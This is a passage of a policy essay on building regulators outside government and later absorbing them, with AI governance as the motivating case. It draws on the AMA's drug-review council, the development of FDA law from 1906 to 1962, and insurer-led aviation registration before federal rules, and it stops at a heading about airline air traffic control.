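# Building Regulators Outside Government and Absorbing Them Later: Precedents and Prospects for Fast-Moving Technology

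## The question, and what it means for government to absorb a regulator

A regulator sets rules for an industry and makes sure firms follow them. Most regulators today are government agencies, which take a long time to set up. A legislature has to pass a statute and provide funding, and then the agency has to hire staff and work out how to test what it oversees. Some regulators began outside government instead. Companies, professions, insurers or charitable foundations set them up, and they worked for years without legal powers before government took over their work or made their rules binding. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this approach because the technology changes faster than legislatures act.

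AI developers change their models much faster than Congress passes laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers alter frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, almost weekly. Many of the legal thresholds that lawmakers had based on a model's characteristics missed the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which were plainly at the frontier. In June 2026, two House members released a 269-page draft AI law. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Speaker of the House said that month that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*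 (WLRN, 2026).

Passing a bill would not end the wait for a working regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three bills in early December for a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and most measures in the strongest bill would start only after 18 months. Funding can also be delayed, even when hardly anyone objects. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, estimated that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, would cost about $84 million a year, and attributed its continued lack of that funding to inertia and low political salience.

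Watney, who runs public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, then asked whether institutions of this sort could grow faster outside government, so that officials could "graft them onto the bureaucracy later." He asked because with AI there may not be time for a decade of trial and error, but he did not answer the question.

### Which of a regulator's tasks need the law

Regulators set standards, inspect, license and punish. Some of these tasks depend much more than others on legal force. A rule has legal force if breaking it brings a penalty that courts will uphold.

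Anybody can write a standard, and Brookings' *What Is Private Governance?* describes several ways that private rules gain authority. Courts treat them as evidence of good practice, agencies enforce them, legislatures copy them into law, and some bind because everyone accepts them, as with the safety marks of the testing company UL. In 1996 Congress told federal agencies to use private consensus standards, with some exceptions. Between 1998 and 2011 the agencies replaced 3,579 government standards with private ones.

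Inspection that depends on a firm's consent stops working when the firm refuses, and frontier AI developers can easily refuse. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observed in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that developers grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An external evaluator (an organization independent of a developer that tests its models or audits its safeguards) sees only what the developer chooses to show.

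Licensing in the strict sense needs a statute. A private body can issue certificates, and buyers or insurers may insist on them, but only a law can make it illegal to operate without one. A private body can also punish firms to some extent without a statute, by publishing a firm's name, withdrawing a certificate or expelling a member. The Better Business Bureaus, local American bodies that businesses have funded since 1912 to police deceptive advertising, achieved a lot through this kind of publicity. By the end of the 1920s they employed more people than the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that also policed deceptive marketing, though no legislature had delegated authority to them (Balleisen 2017, *American Better Business Bureaus, the Truth-in-Advertising Movement*). The FTC later ruled that compulsory sanctions would intrude on its jurisdiction, and from the 1970s on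 the bureaus drifted toward the interests of the businesses that paid their dues.

### What can become of an outside body

An outside body, in what follows, is any organization that does regulatory or other public work without being part of government, whoever founded it or pays for it. Absorption means that government takes over its work, with or without its staff, rules and records. Such a body can end up in one of five ways:

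- Absorption with its staff: the people move into a government agency and carry on the work there.
- Replacement: a new public body takes over the function, and the outside body closes. This is still absorption, since the work passes to the state.
- Statutory recognition: the body stays private, but a law makes its rules binding under a public supervisor.
- Lasting independence: the body carries on outside government with no law behind its rules, as the Better Business Bureaus have.
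- Closure without a successor: the body shuts down and nobody takes up its work.

Statutory recognition often takes the form of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervising agency approves, changes or rejects the SRO's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. Recent proposals for an AI regulator modeled on those in American finance are of this type.

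Official status changes a private body even when it stays private. The US government relies on a private commission to decide which hospitals may receive Medicare and Medicaid money, and few hospitals could survive without it. Brookings notes that a group in this position gains stature, size and income, but can lose its independence.

### The case for starting outside

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, has argued at length for private governance. In early 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that nobody yet knew how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of an AI system, so the first rules would probably be wrong and need repeated revision. He argued that governments are bad at this, partly by design, because a state can seize property and imprison people, so citizens want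 its rules to be stable and predictable. A private body has no such powers and is therefore freer to experiment. Ball suggested that government might later codify the practices that had worked, or leave the private bodies in place and supervise them. He wrote that codification has happened often in American history but gave no examples.

If a regulator outside government can revise its methods quickly because it cannot coerce anyone, it will probably lose some of that speed when government absorbs it and gives its rules legal force. Government would lock in bad methods if it absorbed the regulator too early, but the public goes without protection until it does.

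Ball partly withdraws the common complaint that fixed pay scales and slow hiring keep experts out of government. A footnote to his longer paper grants that the British and American AI safety institutes, the main evidence for building capacity inside government, have by most accounts hired well, and he leaves recruitment off his list of problems specific to government. He puts more weight on money and trust. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips often has bipartisan support but still lacks the funds to do the job properly, whereas he expects philanthropists to fund a private body generously. Developers also worry that antitrust authorities would object if they shared safety information directly with each other. They need an intermediary, preferably one that won't pass the information to an agency able to use it against them. An industry group, the Frontier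 Model Forum, already acts as one.

Under Ball's own design, government would authorize and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to be certified by one of them would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, Ball described the federal government's nominally voluntary testing program as licensing in practice. He said the piece did not represent OpenAI's views. According to a summary by SmarterX, he wants private, government-certified auditors to check each developer against its own published safety framework instead.

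Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more worried about what happens if government stays slow. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the foundation, describes a default future in which public functions, including regulation, shift into private hands. His small-scale precedent is New York's taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as platforms with their own ratings and monitoring displaced a public commission. In this scenario, agencies still send human inspectors to farms and workplaces, while consumers come to rely on private systems that automatically vouch for food and products. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) calls the danger an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI.

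Hammond favors building new institutions. He told Statecraft that reformers who work from within get co-opted, and that when things are broken enough "you're often better off starting greenfield." Jen Pahlka, who writes on why government handles technology badly, did not disagree, but warned that the process is very bloody unless somebody manages it well. A greenfield agency can sit inside government, so Hammond's argument supports a new agency more clearly than an outside one. An outside body that the state never absorbed would look rather like the future he fears. By contrast, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends private or non-US alternatives as a backstop in case federal capacity collapses.

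### The case against

The most serious objection is that a private regulator has no power to compel. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, raised it in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a July 2025 article in The Dispatch about a California bill that would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met a private regulator's standards. A private regulator cannot stop a reckless release. The scheme relies on the threat of lawsuits, which come after the harm, and Leicht doubts that lawsuits deter people who expect their next model to remake the world.

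He also thinks that relying on private bodies weakens the state, because officials have less reason to keep up with the technology when somebody else is doing the work. This seems a particular problem for a plan to absorb a private regulator later, since an agency that has lost touch with the technology will be in no condition to take over a technical organization. Leicht would accept private governance only alongside a serious expansion of government's own capacity.

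Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to schemes in which developers choose and pay the organizations that certify them. Credit-rating agencies worked that way before the 2008 financial crisis, and issuers of securities shopped for the most favorable rating. This is a form of capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Government could license the certifiers and revoke the licenses of lenient ones, but it would need people who can check their technical judgments, and if it had those people it would have much less reason to outsource. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claim. He concedes that private insurers cannot cover the worst catastrophes.

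Ball replies that agencies get captured too, and that a single AI agency would give every profession AI threatens, from lawyers to teachers, one place to lobby for restrictions. That is a fair criticism of agencies, but it does little to defend a certifier whose income depends on its clients' goodwill. Foundation money would avoid the conflict Weil describes, but it would not give the certifier access to any developer.

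Private regulators can acquire expertise more easily than legitimacy. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) accept much of the case for private expertise, since governments have a "technical deficit", meaning they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. But industry standards have a "democratic deficit", because how much risk to accept for how much benefit is a choice about values that engineers have no special right to make. Hadfield and Clark would have governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. (Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable level.) Nguyen and colleagues add that allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the arbiter of international standards. Ball himself says the trust his approach requires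 is a risk, though he thinks it is worth taking.

Methods can also become entrenched. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, thought it might be quicker and cheaper to build a new institution than to change an old one, but warned that institutions are difficult to alter once they exist and that their early design constrains what governments can do later. Ball has the same fear about early regulation, and told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Lock-in is therefore a risk of moving first, whether inside government or outside it, and it matters more where testing is immature. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and recommend that any new body treat its early results as provisional and revise its methods regularly.

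### Choosing cases, and the ones that left no trace

*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private governance of AI, cites two precedents: the American railroads, which standardized time zones and signaling among themselves, and the stock exchanges that Congress recognized as self-regulatory organizations after the 1929 crash. It concludes, "History shows us that this simply works."

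Both examples survived, which makes them easier to study. An outside body that became an agency, or whose rules a statute made binding, tends to leave hearings, annual reports and sometimes an official history, while one that ran out of money early may leave almost nothing. Nobody has collected data on private regulators as a whole, according to Brookings, and they are hard even to identify, so the share that failed is unknown.

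The historical cases come from medicine, aviation, public health, energy, finance and sport, and the recent ones are the AI institutes and proposals of 2023 to 2026. They qualify because the same questions can be asked of each: when the body began work, when its rules gained legal force, what event prompted the change, what passed to government and what was lost in the process. Their outcomes vary, and include a body that the state replaced and one that it never absorbed. The cases can show how a transfer happens and what its drawbacks are. But because they are not a random sample and almost certainly overrepresent successes, they can't show how likely a new outside body is to last long enough to be absorbed.

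## US drug regulation, 1905 to 1962: a regulator built over half a century

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Congress built up the agency's powers over drugs in three main laws, passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Only the 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it. The American Medical Association (AMA), a private national association of doctors, began asking for such evidence in 1905, when it created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to vet the drugs advertised in its journal. The AMA ran a voluntary approval program through the Council until 1955.

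### Three laws, and how long each took

Federal drug testing started before there was much law to enforce. In 1902 Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the federal Bureau of Chemistry, announced a small Drug Laboratory, and Lyman Kebler came from the drug company Smith Kline and French to run it. Kebler soon learned that some of the Bureau's testing chemicals were impure, according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Under an 1848 law, federal inspectors could turn back bad drugs at the ports, but they had no general power over drugs made in the United States.

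The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act banned interstate trade in mislabeled and adulterated drugs. The Bureau enforced it, and the FDA later inherited that work. Wiley had lobbied for the law for years and, according to the FDA, united women's clubs, state officials, pharmacists and the AMA behind it. The final push came from Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about meat-packing, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Unlike the 1938 law, the 1906 act did not follow a mass poisoning with a known death toll.

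The Act did not require drugs to work. In 1910 the government went to court over a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer and lost. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1911 that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false promises of a cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false therapeutic claims on labels if the seller intended to defraud. Intent was hard to prove. *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (Waxman, 2003) describes the case of Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy. The FDA traced diabetics who had taken it and found that many had died after giving up insulin, but it lost its case against the maker because it could not show deliberate fraud.

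In 1933 the FDA asked Congress to replace the 1906 Act, and the fight that followed lasted five years. The agency toured the country with an exhibit of dangerous products that a reporter named the Chamber of Horrors. In 1934 it investigated dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that raised metabolism to dangerous levels and caused many deaths and injuries. The law did not require drugs to be safe, so the FDA could only post warnings.

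In 1937 the Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Chronology of Drug Regulation in the United States*. Massengill's only legal offense was calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. President Roosevelt signed the new law the following June.

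The 1938 Act required companies to test new drugs for safety and send the results to the FDA before selling them. It also let the agency inspect factories and removed the need to prove intent to defraud. The FDA received more than 1,200 applications in the first year. But companies still did not have to show that their drugs worked. If the FDA thought a claim was false, it had to prove this in court while the drug stayed on sale.

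This did not change for 24 years. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but it lacked enough support in the Senate. Late that year it became clear that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. A revised bill passed in October 1962. The revisions removed most of Kefauver's measures to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

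The power Congress had granted in 1938 worked reasonably well against thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to let the drug onto the American market because the maker's safety data were insufficient, and she held out despite pressure from the company. But the FDA could not control experimental use, which the rules mostly did not cover, and the Merrell company had given doctors more than two million tablets as an investigational drug. The 1962 amendments closed that gap by requiring animal studies before human trials, details of each trial and the informed consent of the people in it.

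The 1962 amendments also required proof of effectiveness, which had little to do with thalidomide. Kefauver's bill already included that requirement before the tragedy created enough support to pass it. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that histories of drug regulation told through one harmful drug after another can miss the institutional story. In this case, Congress already had each of the two bills before the drug disaster that led to its passage.

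### How the AMA's Council worked

The Council was technically an advisory committee on advertising. But when Simmons (1905), the editor of the AMA's journal, announced it in *Letter from Chicago*, he explained that it would judge products whether or not anyone wanted to advertise them. Those that passed would go into a book called *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The Council's 15 founding members included the federal chemists Wiley and Kebler.

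A company that wanted its product in the book had to disclose the composition for publication and supply a method for checking it. The AMA set up its own laboratory to do the checking. The company also had to avoid misleading names and exaggerated claims, justify the combination if the product was a mixture, and, with some exceptions, not advertise the product to the public. *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919), written by the Council's secretary, describes these rules. It gives the example of Venarsen, which its maker described vaguely as an organic arsenic compound. Some doctors injected it in the belief that it resembled salvarsan, an established arsenic drug, but its arsenic was in a notoriously inactive form.

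Judging whether a drug worked was harder than analyzing it. The Council and outside experts reviewed evidence that companies submitted, much of it testimonials from doctors. Most of the profession then accepted personal impressions as dependable evidence, and Puckner confessed that it was often almost embarrassing to dismiss the word of a well-meaning physician. The Council also sponsored some research, for instance on strychnine as a treatment for heart disease, but it mainly reviewed other people's data.

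Two of its procedures were rather modern. It usually accepted a product for only three years, then re-examined it and kept it in the book only if the claims still held up. When it found fault with a product, it told the company first and published a critical report only if the company could not or would not fix the problem.

The Council could not ban anything. Its leverage came from the AMA's journals, which companies needed to reach doctors and which refused advertisements for products that failed the Council's standards. Morris Fishbein, who then edited the AMA's main journal, wrote in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the AMA charged manufacturers nothing for examining their products and funded the work from its publications. This arrangement partly avoided the conflict of interest that Weil sees in certifiers whom developers choose and pay, but much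 of a medical journal's income still comes from advertisers.

Outside its own publications, the AMA had to rely on persuasion. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905) complained that few medical journals had even mentioned the Council's report on remedies containing the drug acetanilid, three months after it appeared. The AMA then asked the whole medical press to refuse advertisements for products that the Council had not approved. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) rejected this request on behalf of the independent journals as "gratuitous and unreasonable." *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused the Michigan medical society, whose journal was friendly to the AMA, of publishing advertising of a kind its own rules prohibited. The Council had more success in medical education, where many state examining boards limited their questions on drugs to the Council's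 list of useful drugs.

### What the Council could not stop

A rejected product stayed on sale. Its maker could still advertise in other journals, send salesmen to doctors' offices and, if it gave up hope of the Council's approval, sell directly to the public. Puckner admitted that companies drowned out the Council's reports, because each report appeared once while the advertisements kept running. He thought promoters spent thousands of dollars for every dollar spent on what he called rational medicine. Some respectable companies sold most of their products honestly but kept a few profitable ones outside the rules.

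The Council also could not make a company submit a drug. R. T. Stormont, its secretary in the 1950s, acknowledged in a 1953 article also called *New and Nonofficial Remedies* that some plainly useful drugs were missing from the book, usually because the maker had neglected to submit them. He also admitted that companies were introducing drugs so fast that each annual edition was partly out of date when it appeared.

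In February 1955 the AMA ended its Seal of Acceptance, the mark that went with the Council's approval. Boston Review's *The Antibiotic Era* describes this as a reduction in oversight just as new styles of drug marketing were taking off. The AMA's reasons are unclear, but one possibility is money. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* reports that drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924, when Fishbein took over from Simmons as editor. Simmons had compared working with drug advertisers to Faust's deal with the devil. Fishbein cultivated their executives, and for more than 25 years the journal also carried cigarette advertisements. A program that turned advertisers away would have cost the AMA more each year.

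Stormont's article suggests another explanation, that the work was becoming both harder and less necessary. New drugs kept arriving, and doctors by then relied on manufacturers and government regulators to ensure that drugs were pure and of the right strength. Both explanations seem plausible, and both could be true. But government had not taken over the rest of the Council's job. For the seven years after the seal ended, no public body checked that a drug worked before it went on sale, unless it was an antibiotic. Waxman records that witnesses at the congressional hearings of that period said doctors had no reliable source on whether a drug was effective.

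### What the FDA took from the Council

The AMA's program was never absorbed in the way that the rest of these cases might suggest.

The Council's rules never gained legal force, and its seal program closed seven years before Congress required proof that drugs were effective. Federal regulation therefore came closer to replacing the Council's program than to absorbing it.

People mostly moved the other way, from government to the AMA. Wiley and Kebler were already federal officials when they joined the Council. Theodore Klumpp, who ran the FDA's Drug Division when the first safety applications came in, left for the AMA in 1941. The Robert Stormont who headed the FDA's medical division from 1947 was apparently the same man who later became the Council's secretary. Through these people, each side probably learned the other's methods, which suggests that having a private reviewer did not cut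 the government off from drug evaluation.

The Council's methods were similar to those the FDA later used. The Council put the burden of proof on the manufacturer and required evidence for each therapeutic claim, as federal law did from 1962. It used outside experts to review products, and the FDA formed its first standing advisory committee to help carry out the 1962 amendments. These similarities don't prove that the FDA copied the Council, since any serious drug reviewer might arrive at the same rules.

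The route into law is better documented for drug names. The Council worked with companies to choose a nonproprietary name for each new drug, and Stormont wrote that two reference books of drug standards, the *United States Pharmacopeia* and the *National Formulary*, usually adopted these names later. Eleven physicians founded the *Pharmacopeia* in 1820, and J. Roy Doty of the American Dental Association, writing alongside Stormont, noted that the 1938 Act officially recognized the standards in both books. Some of the Council's technical work therefore entered the legal system through another private body whose standards the Act recognized.

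The federal system left out two of the Council's practices. The Council's acceptance of a drug expired after three years, but FDA approval had no such limit. The Council also rejected needless variations on established drugs, whereas the 1962 law did not require a new drug to be any better than those already on sale.

### Borrowing experts for the backlog

The 1962 amendments applied to old drugs as well as new ones. The FDA had approved thousands of products since 1938 on the basis of safety alone, and it now had to decide which of them worked. In 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of distinguished scientists that advises the government, to review these drugs. The academy's *Organized Collections* puts their number at 3,000 to 4,000.

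The Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, divided the work among 30 panels, each covering certain kinds of disease. Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba* that the drugs under review made up 80 percent of the medicines Americans used, and that the makers of a significant proportion of them could not back up one or more of their claims. The panels covered more than 16,000 therapeutic claims and submitted their last report in 1969, about three years after they started. According to Waxman, more than 80 percent of the uses for which companies had promoted these drugs lacked adequate evidence.

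The FDA then had to turn scientific opinions into legal decisions, which took much longer. Five of the panels had reviewed products that combined antibiotics in fixed proportions, such as Upjohn's Panalba. Upjohn went to court, and in 1970 an appeals court ruled that commercial success was not substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective. In 1973 the Supreme Court allowed the agency to act against whole classes of products by regulation instead of suing over them one at a time. The FDA had taken final action on 90 percent of the products by September 1981. By 1984, by its own account, it had completed action on 3,443 products, with 2,225 found effective, 1,051 found not effective, and 167 listed as pending. Waxman reports that 1,099 products eventually had to come off the market, probably because some of the pending drugs failed later.

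The Academy's panels had no authority over any company. They could work quickly because the FDA already had the legal power to act on their findings and the manufacturers bore the burden of proof. The Council had reviewed the same sort of evidence for half a century but could not remove any product from sale. The FDA used the method again in 1972, when it convened 17 expert panels of its own to review the roughly 1,000 active ingredients in nonprescription drugs.

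### Where the time went

Drug regulation took more than five decades to build, but much of that time was spent waiting for Congress to act, often after the government had found out what was wrong. The history is therefore weaker support than it seems for Watney's worry that AI leaves too little time for trial and error.

Federal regulators mostly waited in the years before 1938. Their chemists already knew that the cancer remedy was worthless and that Banbar and dinitrophenol were killing people, which was enough science to act on all three. Money was also short. In 1955, 17 years after Congress told the FDA to review every new drug for safety, a citizens' committee recommended that the agency at least triple its staff.

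Meanwhile the agency was learning how to test drugs. Its chemists worked out how to measure morphine and nitroglycerin in mixtures, and from 1926 to 1930 they helped supply standard samples of drugs such as digitalis so that laboratories could compare results. The FDA started testing penicillin in 1943 as part of the war effort, and in 1945 Congress required it to certify every batch. Maliha (2018), in *Obsolete to Useful to Obsolete Once Again*, counts the antibiotic rules among the agency's first attempts to regulate effectiveness and thinks they helped people accept broader regulation. All of this work happened during the political delays, so it added less to the total time than its own length suggests.

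Learning to judge effectiveness took longer, and the two kinds of delay are hard to separate here. In the hearings before the 1962 law, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna said that adequately controlled comparisons of the drugs under discussion were almost impossible to find. Waxman attributes this to companies rarely running proper tests of effectiveness when nobody required them. If that is right, some of the learning could not start until the law changed, and an outside body without legal power would have had the same problem. The Council could ask for better evidence in return for advertising space, but only from companies that wanted the space.

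An outside body could still shorten the time spent learning. The Council demanded evidence for therapeutic claims 57 years before federal law did, and the Academy's panels got through a backlog in about three years. It is much less clear that one could shorten the wait for a disaster or a vote. The AMA did help Wiley pass the 1906 Act, but the Act did not control drug advertising, and three decades later Fishbein was still hoping for a law that would.

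An outside body might have workable rules ready when the vote comes. Roosevelt signed the 1938 Act within a year of the Elixir deaths because a bill had been in Congress since 1933, and Kefauver's bill was already there when the thalidomide news broke. Neither bill came from a private regulator, so this is only an analogy. But tests that companies had already used for several years would probably be easier to write into law quickly than untried ones.

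Rules adopted in a hurry can also be bad. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the 1938 and 1962 laws crisis-driven and blames them for locking in animal testing. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so routine tests on them would have missed the harm. This account is one-sided, since the laws also took about a thousand ineffective drugs off the market, but legal requirements are hard to revise. The FDA kept certifying batches of antibiotics until 1982, long after, in Maliha's view, science had made the rule outdated.

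Building a regulator does not have to take fifty years. The federal government took over air traffic control from the airlines far faster. Drugs were easier to evaluate than AI in one respect. Frontier models keep changing, whereas a drug's formula was supposed to stay the same, so the Council could accept a product for three years. Even so, the Council's book had fallen behind by 1953. Drug companies also needed to advertise in journals, which gave the Council leverage over them that no external evaluator has over AI developers.

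## US civil aviation, 1920 to 1936: insurers and airlines regulate first

The federal government had no safety rules for civilian flying until 1926, and ten years later it was running air traffic control. Private organizations started both jobs. From 1921, aircraft insurers relied on a register of pilots and planes, but it covered very few of either and closed before there was a federal agency to take it over. In 1935 the airlines opened a control center at Newark, New Jersey, and the government took over the center and its staff about seven months later.

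In the early 1920s an American could build an airplane in the backyard and carry paying passengers in it without a federal license. After the First World War the army sold its surplus trainers, and a Curtiss Jenny cost about $300, the price of a Model T Ford, according to Watner's *Chaos in the Air?*, an essay that argues against government regulation of flying. According to an industry group's figures reported in Time magazine, about 1,200 civilian planes flew in 1922. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, while freelance "gypsy" pilots had 122.

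The Aero Club of America, a private organization, had licensed airplane pilots since 1909 and had 3,544 certificate holders by 1919. But it could enforce its safety rules only by barring offenders from competitions and record attempts, which most pilots never entered.

### The insurers' register

Insurers had more at stake than the Aero Club but no reliable way to tell good pilots from bad ones. They asked applicants to describe their flying experience, and many pilots inflated their hours or left out accidents. In March 1920 five companies formed the National Aircraft Underwriters Association, which began collecting pilots' records and grading them. That July the association asked Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which had tested electrical and fire equipment for insurers since the 1890s, to inspect planes and set manufacturing standards.

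According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, from July 1921 the association's members would insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision, stranding or sinking only if UL had registered it. In August UL published *Rules of the Air*, a booklet covering a pilot's conduct and responsibilities in the air. The rules mattered only to people who wanted insurance. They were at most the first national rules for civilian aircraft, though UL calls them the first in the United States. Connecticut already licensed aircraft, and some cities had their own flying rules.

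To register, a pilot gave UL a full flying history, passed a medical examination and named two references in the aviation industry. R. W. "Shorty" Schroeder, a former army test pilot who had held the world altitude record, checked with each reference by letter. According to *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), pilots with no war experience also had to pass tests the government had devised during the war. In one test, a candidate worked several controls at once while breathing from a tank that was running out of oxygen. Registration lasted 12 months but could lapse sooner if the pilot went 90 days without flying. After a crash that caused an insurance loss, UL automatically suspended the pilot's registration until it had investigated.

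Planes were simpler to register. The owner paid $5 and gave UL details of the plane and its maker, and UL assigned a five-letter mark to paint on the plane. The registration lasted for the life of the plane.

An airworthiness certificate, which UL offered from May 1922, took much more work. A UL engineer inspected the plane and filled in a 17-page form. The owner's pilot then flew it fully loaded, timing its climb and running it at full speed for ten minutes at 1,000 feet, while the engineer watched from the ground for his own safety. The engineer could issue a temporary certificate on the spot. UL's Chicago office issued the final one, valid for a year, after checking the data. UL mostly avoided fixed requirements because it was still developing the method. It had the freedom to experiment that Ball expects private regulators to have.

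Brearley tells of a famous aviator who planned a long-distance flight in the summer of 1922. UL's engineers found his plane below standard, advised him not to use it, refused to register it and wired their findings to the insurance company he had applied to. UL had no power to ground the plane, however, and he took off anyway and wrecked it partway through the flight.

### Why so few pilots registered

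Between 1921 and 1925 UL registered 47 pilots and 44 planes. It issued only 11 airworthiness certificates, although, according to Aviation Week (1922), it had appointed engineers in 32 cities. The country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921 and about as many planes the next year, so UL registered roughly 4 percent of each. By mid-1923 it had already registered 39 of the pilots and 35 of the planes and issued 10 of the certificates, according to Watner.

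Aircraft insurance was voluntary, and the owner of a $300 Jenny biplane had little reason to buy it. The gypsy pilots, who had most of the accidents, were probably the least likely to want a policy.

The insurers were also losing money. Sweeney's *Aircraft Insurance*, a 1928 talk to actuaries, called 1919 to 1921 disastrous years for them. Some paid out twice what they collected in premiums, and by the end of that period the association had practically disbanded for lack of interest. If Sweeney has the dates right, UL opened its register just as the companies behind it were leaving. Only the Travelers Insurance Company persevered, but it sold liability cover, and the UL registration rule applied to policies on the plane itself. Even Travelers warned, in *Airplanes and Safety* (1921), that aviation needed substantial changes before it would attract insurers.

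UL gives a different reason for closing its aviation department in 1925. It says that by 1923 the industry plainly needed government to build airways and airports and to enforce consistent traffic laws. That may well be true, but the program was struggling anyway, with only one new certificate in two years.

The aviation record bears on Weil's proposal for compulsory liability insurance. The insurers' incentive to be strict seems to have worked, since UL was willing to turn down a celebrity. But owners could go without insurance, and insurers could stop selling it. A legal requirement would have made owners buy insurance, but it would not have kept insurers in a business that was losing money.

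### The Commerce Department starts again

Congress regulated drugs in response to disasters, but the main push for regulating aviation came from companies that wanted the public to trust flying. Defenders of states' rights opposed them, fearing that federal regulation would usurp state powers, according to the Coolidge Foundation. Lawyers also doubted that Congress had authority over the air, and the American Bar Association backed a constitutional amendment to settle the matter. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act without an amendment, and President Coolidge signed it on May 20, 1926.

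The Act told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents, and build and run navigation aids. The department created an Aeronautics Branch under William MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped write the law. The Branch made its first official aircraft inspection on December 7 and issued its first regulations on December 31, a little over seven months after the Act, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Branch's modern successor. These regulations were the first national flying rules with legal force. Pilots, owners and mechanics who came under them had until May 1927 to apply for licenses or face a $500 fine.

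The regulations were 45 pages long, according to General Aviation News (2011). They covered much the same subjects as UL had: marking and licensing planes, licensing pilots, and rules of the air. They added licenses for mechanics.

*Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the department had licensed 1,572 pilots and 681 aircraft, and thousands more applications were waiting. In its first year it had licensed more than 30 times as many pilots as UL had registered in four years. The rapid growth of aviation explains some of the difference, but the law surely explains most of it.

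Federal licensing had gaps too. The Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1926) concentrated on flights between states, and a plane that did no interstate business needed an identification number but no inspection. MacCracken told manufacturers that his engineers would check their plans, but that he would rely mainly on voluntary compliance.

There is no sign that any of UL's staff or standards passed to the department. Schroeder left in April 1925 for an aircraft company connected with Ford, and UL closed its aviation department that year, before the Aeronautics Branch existed. The Branch hired its doctors, engineers and inspectors from the aviation industry at large. UL claims only to have done the work before the government did, though it would have good reason to mention any staff or standards the government took over.

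The federal rules resemble UL's, but that does not show that federal officials copied them. UL had taken its system of marks from the international air convention of 1919 and its pilot tests from the wartime government, and federal officials could use the same sources. The Aeronautics Branch replaced UL only in a loose sense. UL had already stopped this work, and it had no current pilot registrations to hand over because each expired after a year.

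The Aero Club is more likely to have influenced federal regulation. In 1922 it merged into the National Aeronautic Association, which lobbied for the Act, and MacCracken sat on the association's board until he joined the government.

Private organizations again set their own requirements for aviation once the law was in place. New insurers entered the market from 1926, and by 1928 they used federal licenses as a starting point. A transport pilot needed 200 hours of solo flying to take the federal test, but Sweeney reported that underwriters still did not accept every transport pilot. Some would insure a pilot in a three-engined Fokker but not in a three-engined Ford until he had experience with the Ford. UL also returned to aviation on a smaller scale. UL Standards & Engagement's *Celebrating National Aviation Day* lists the organization's current standards for drones and for containing battery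 fires.

### The airlines build a control center

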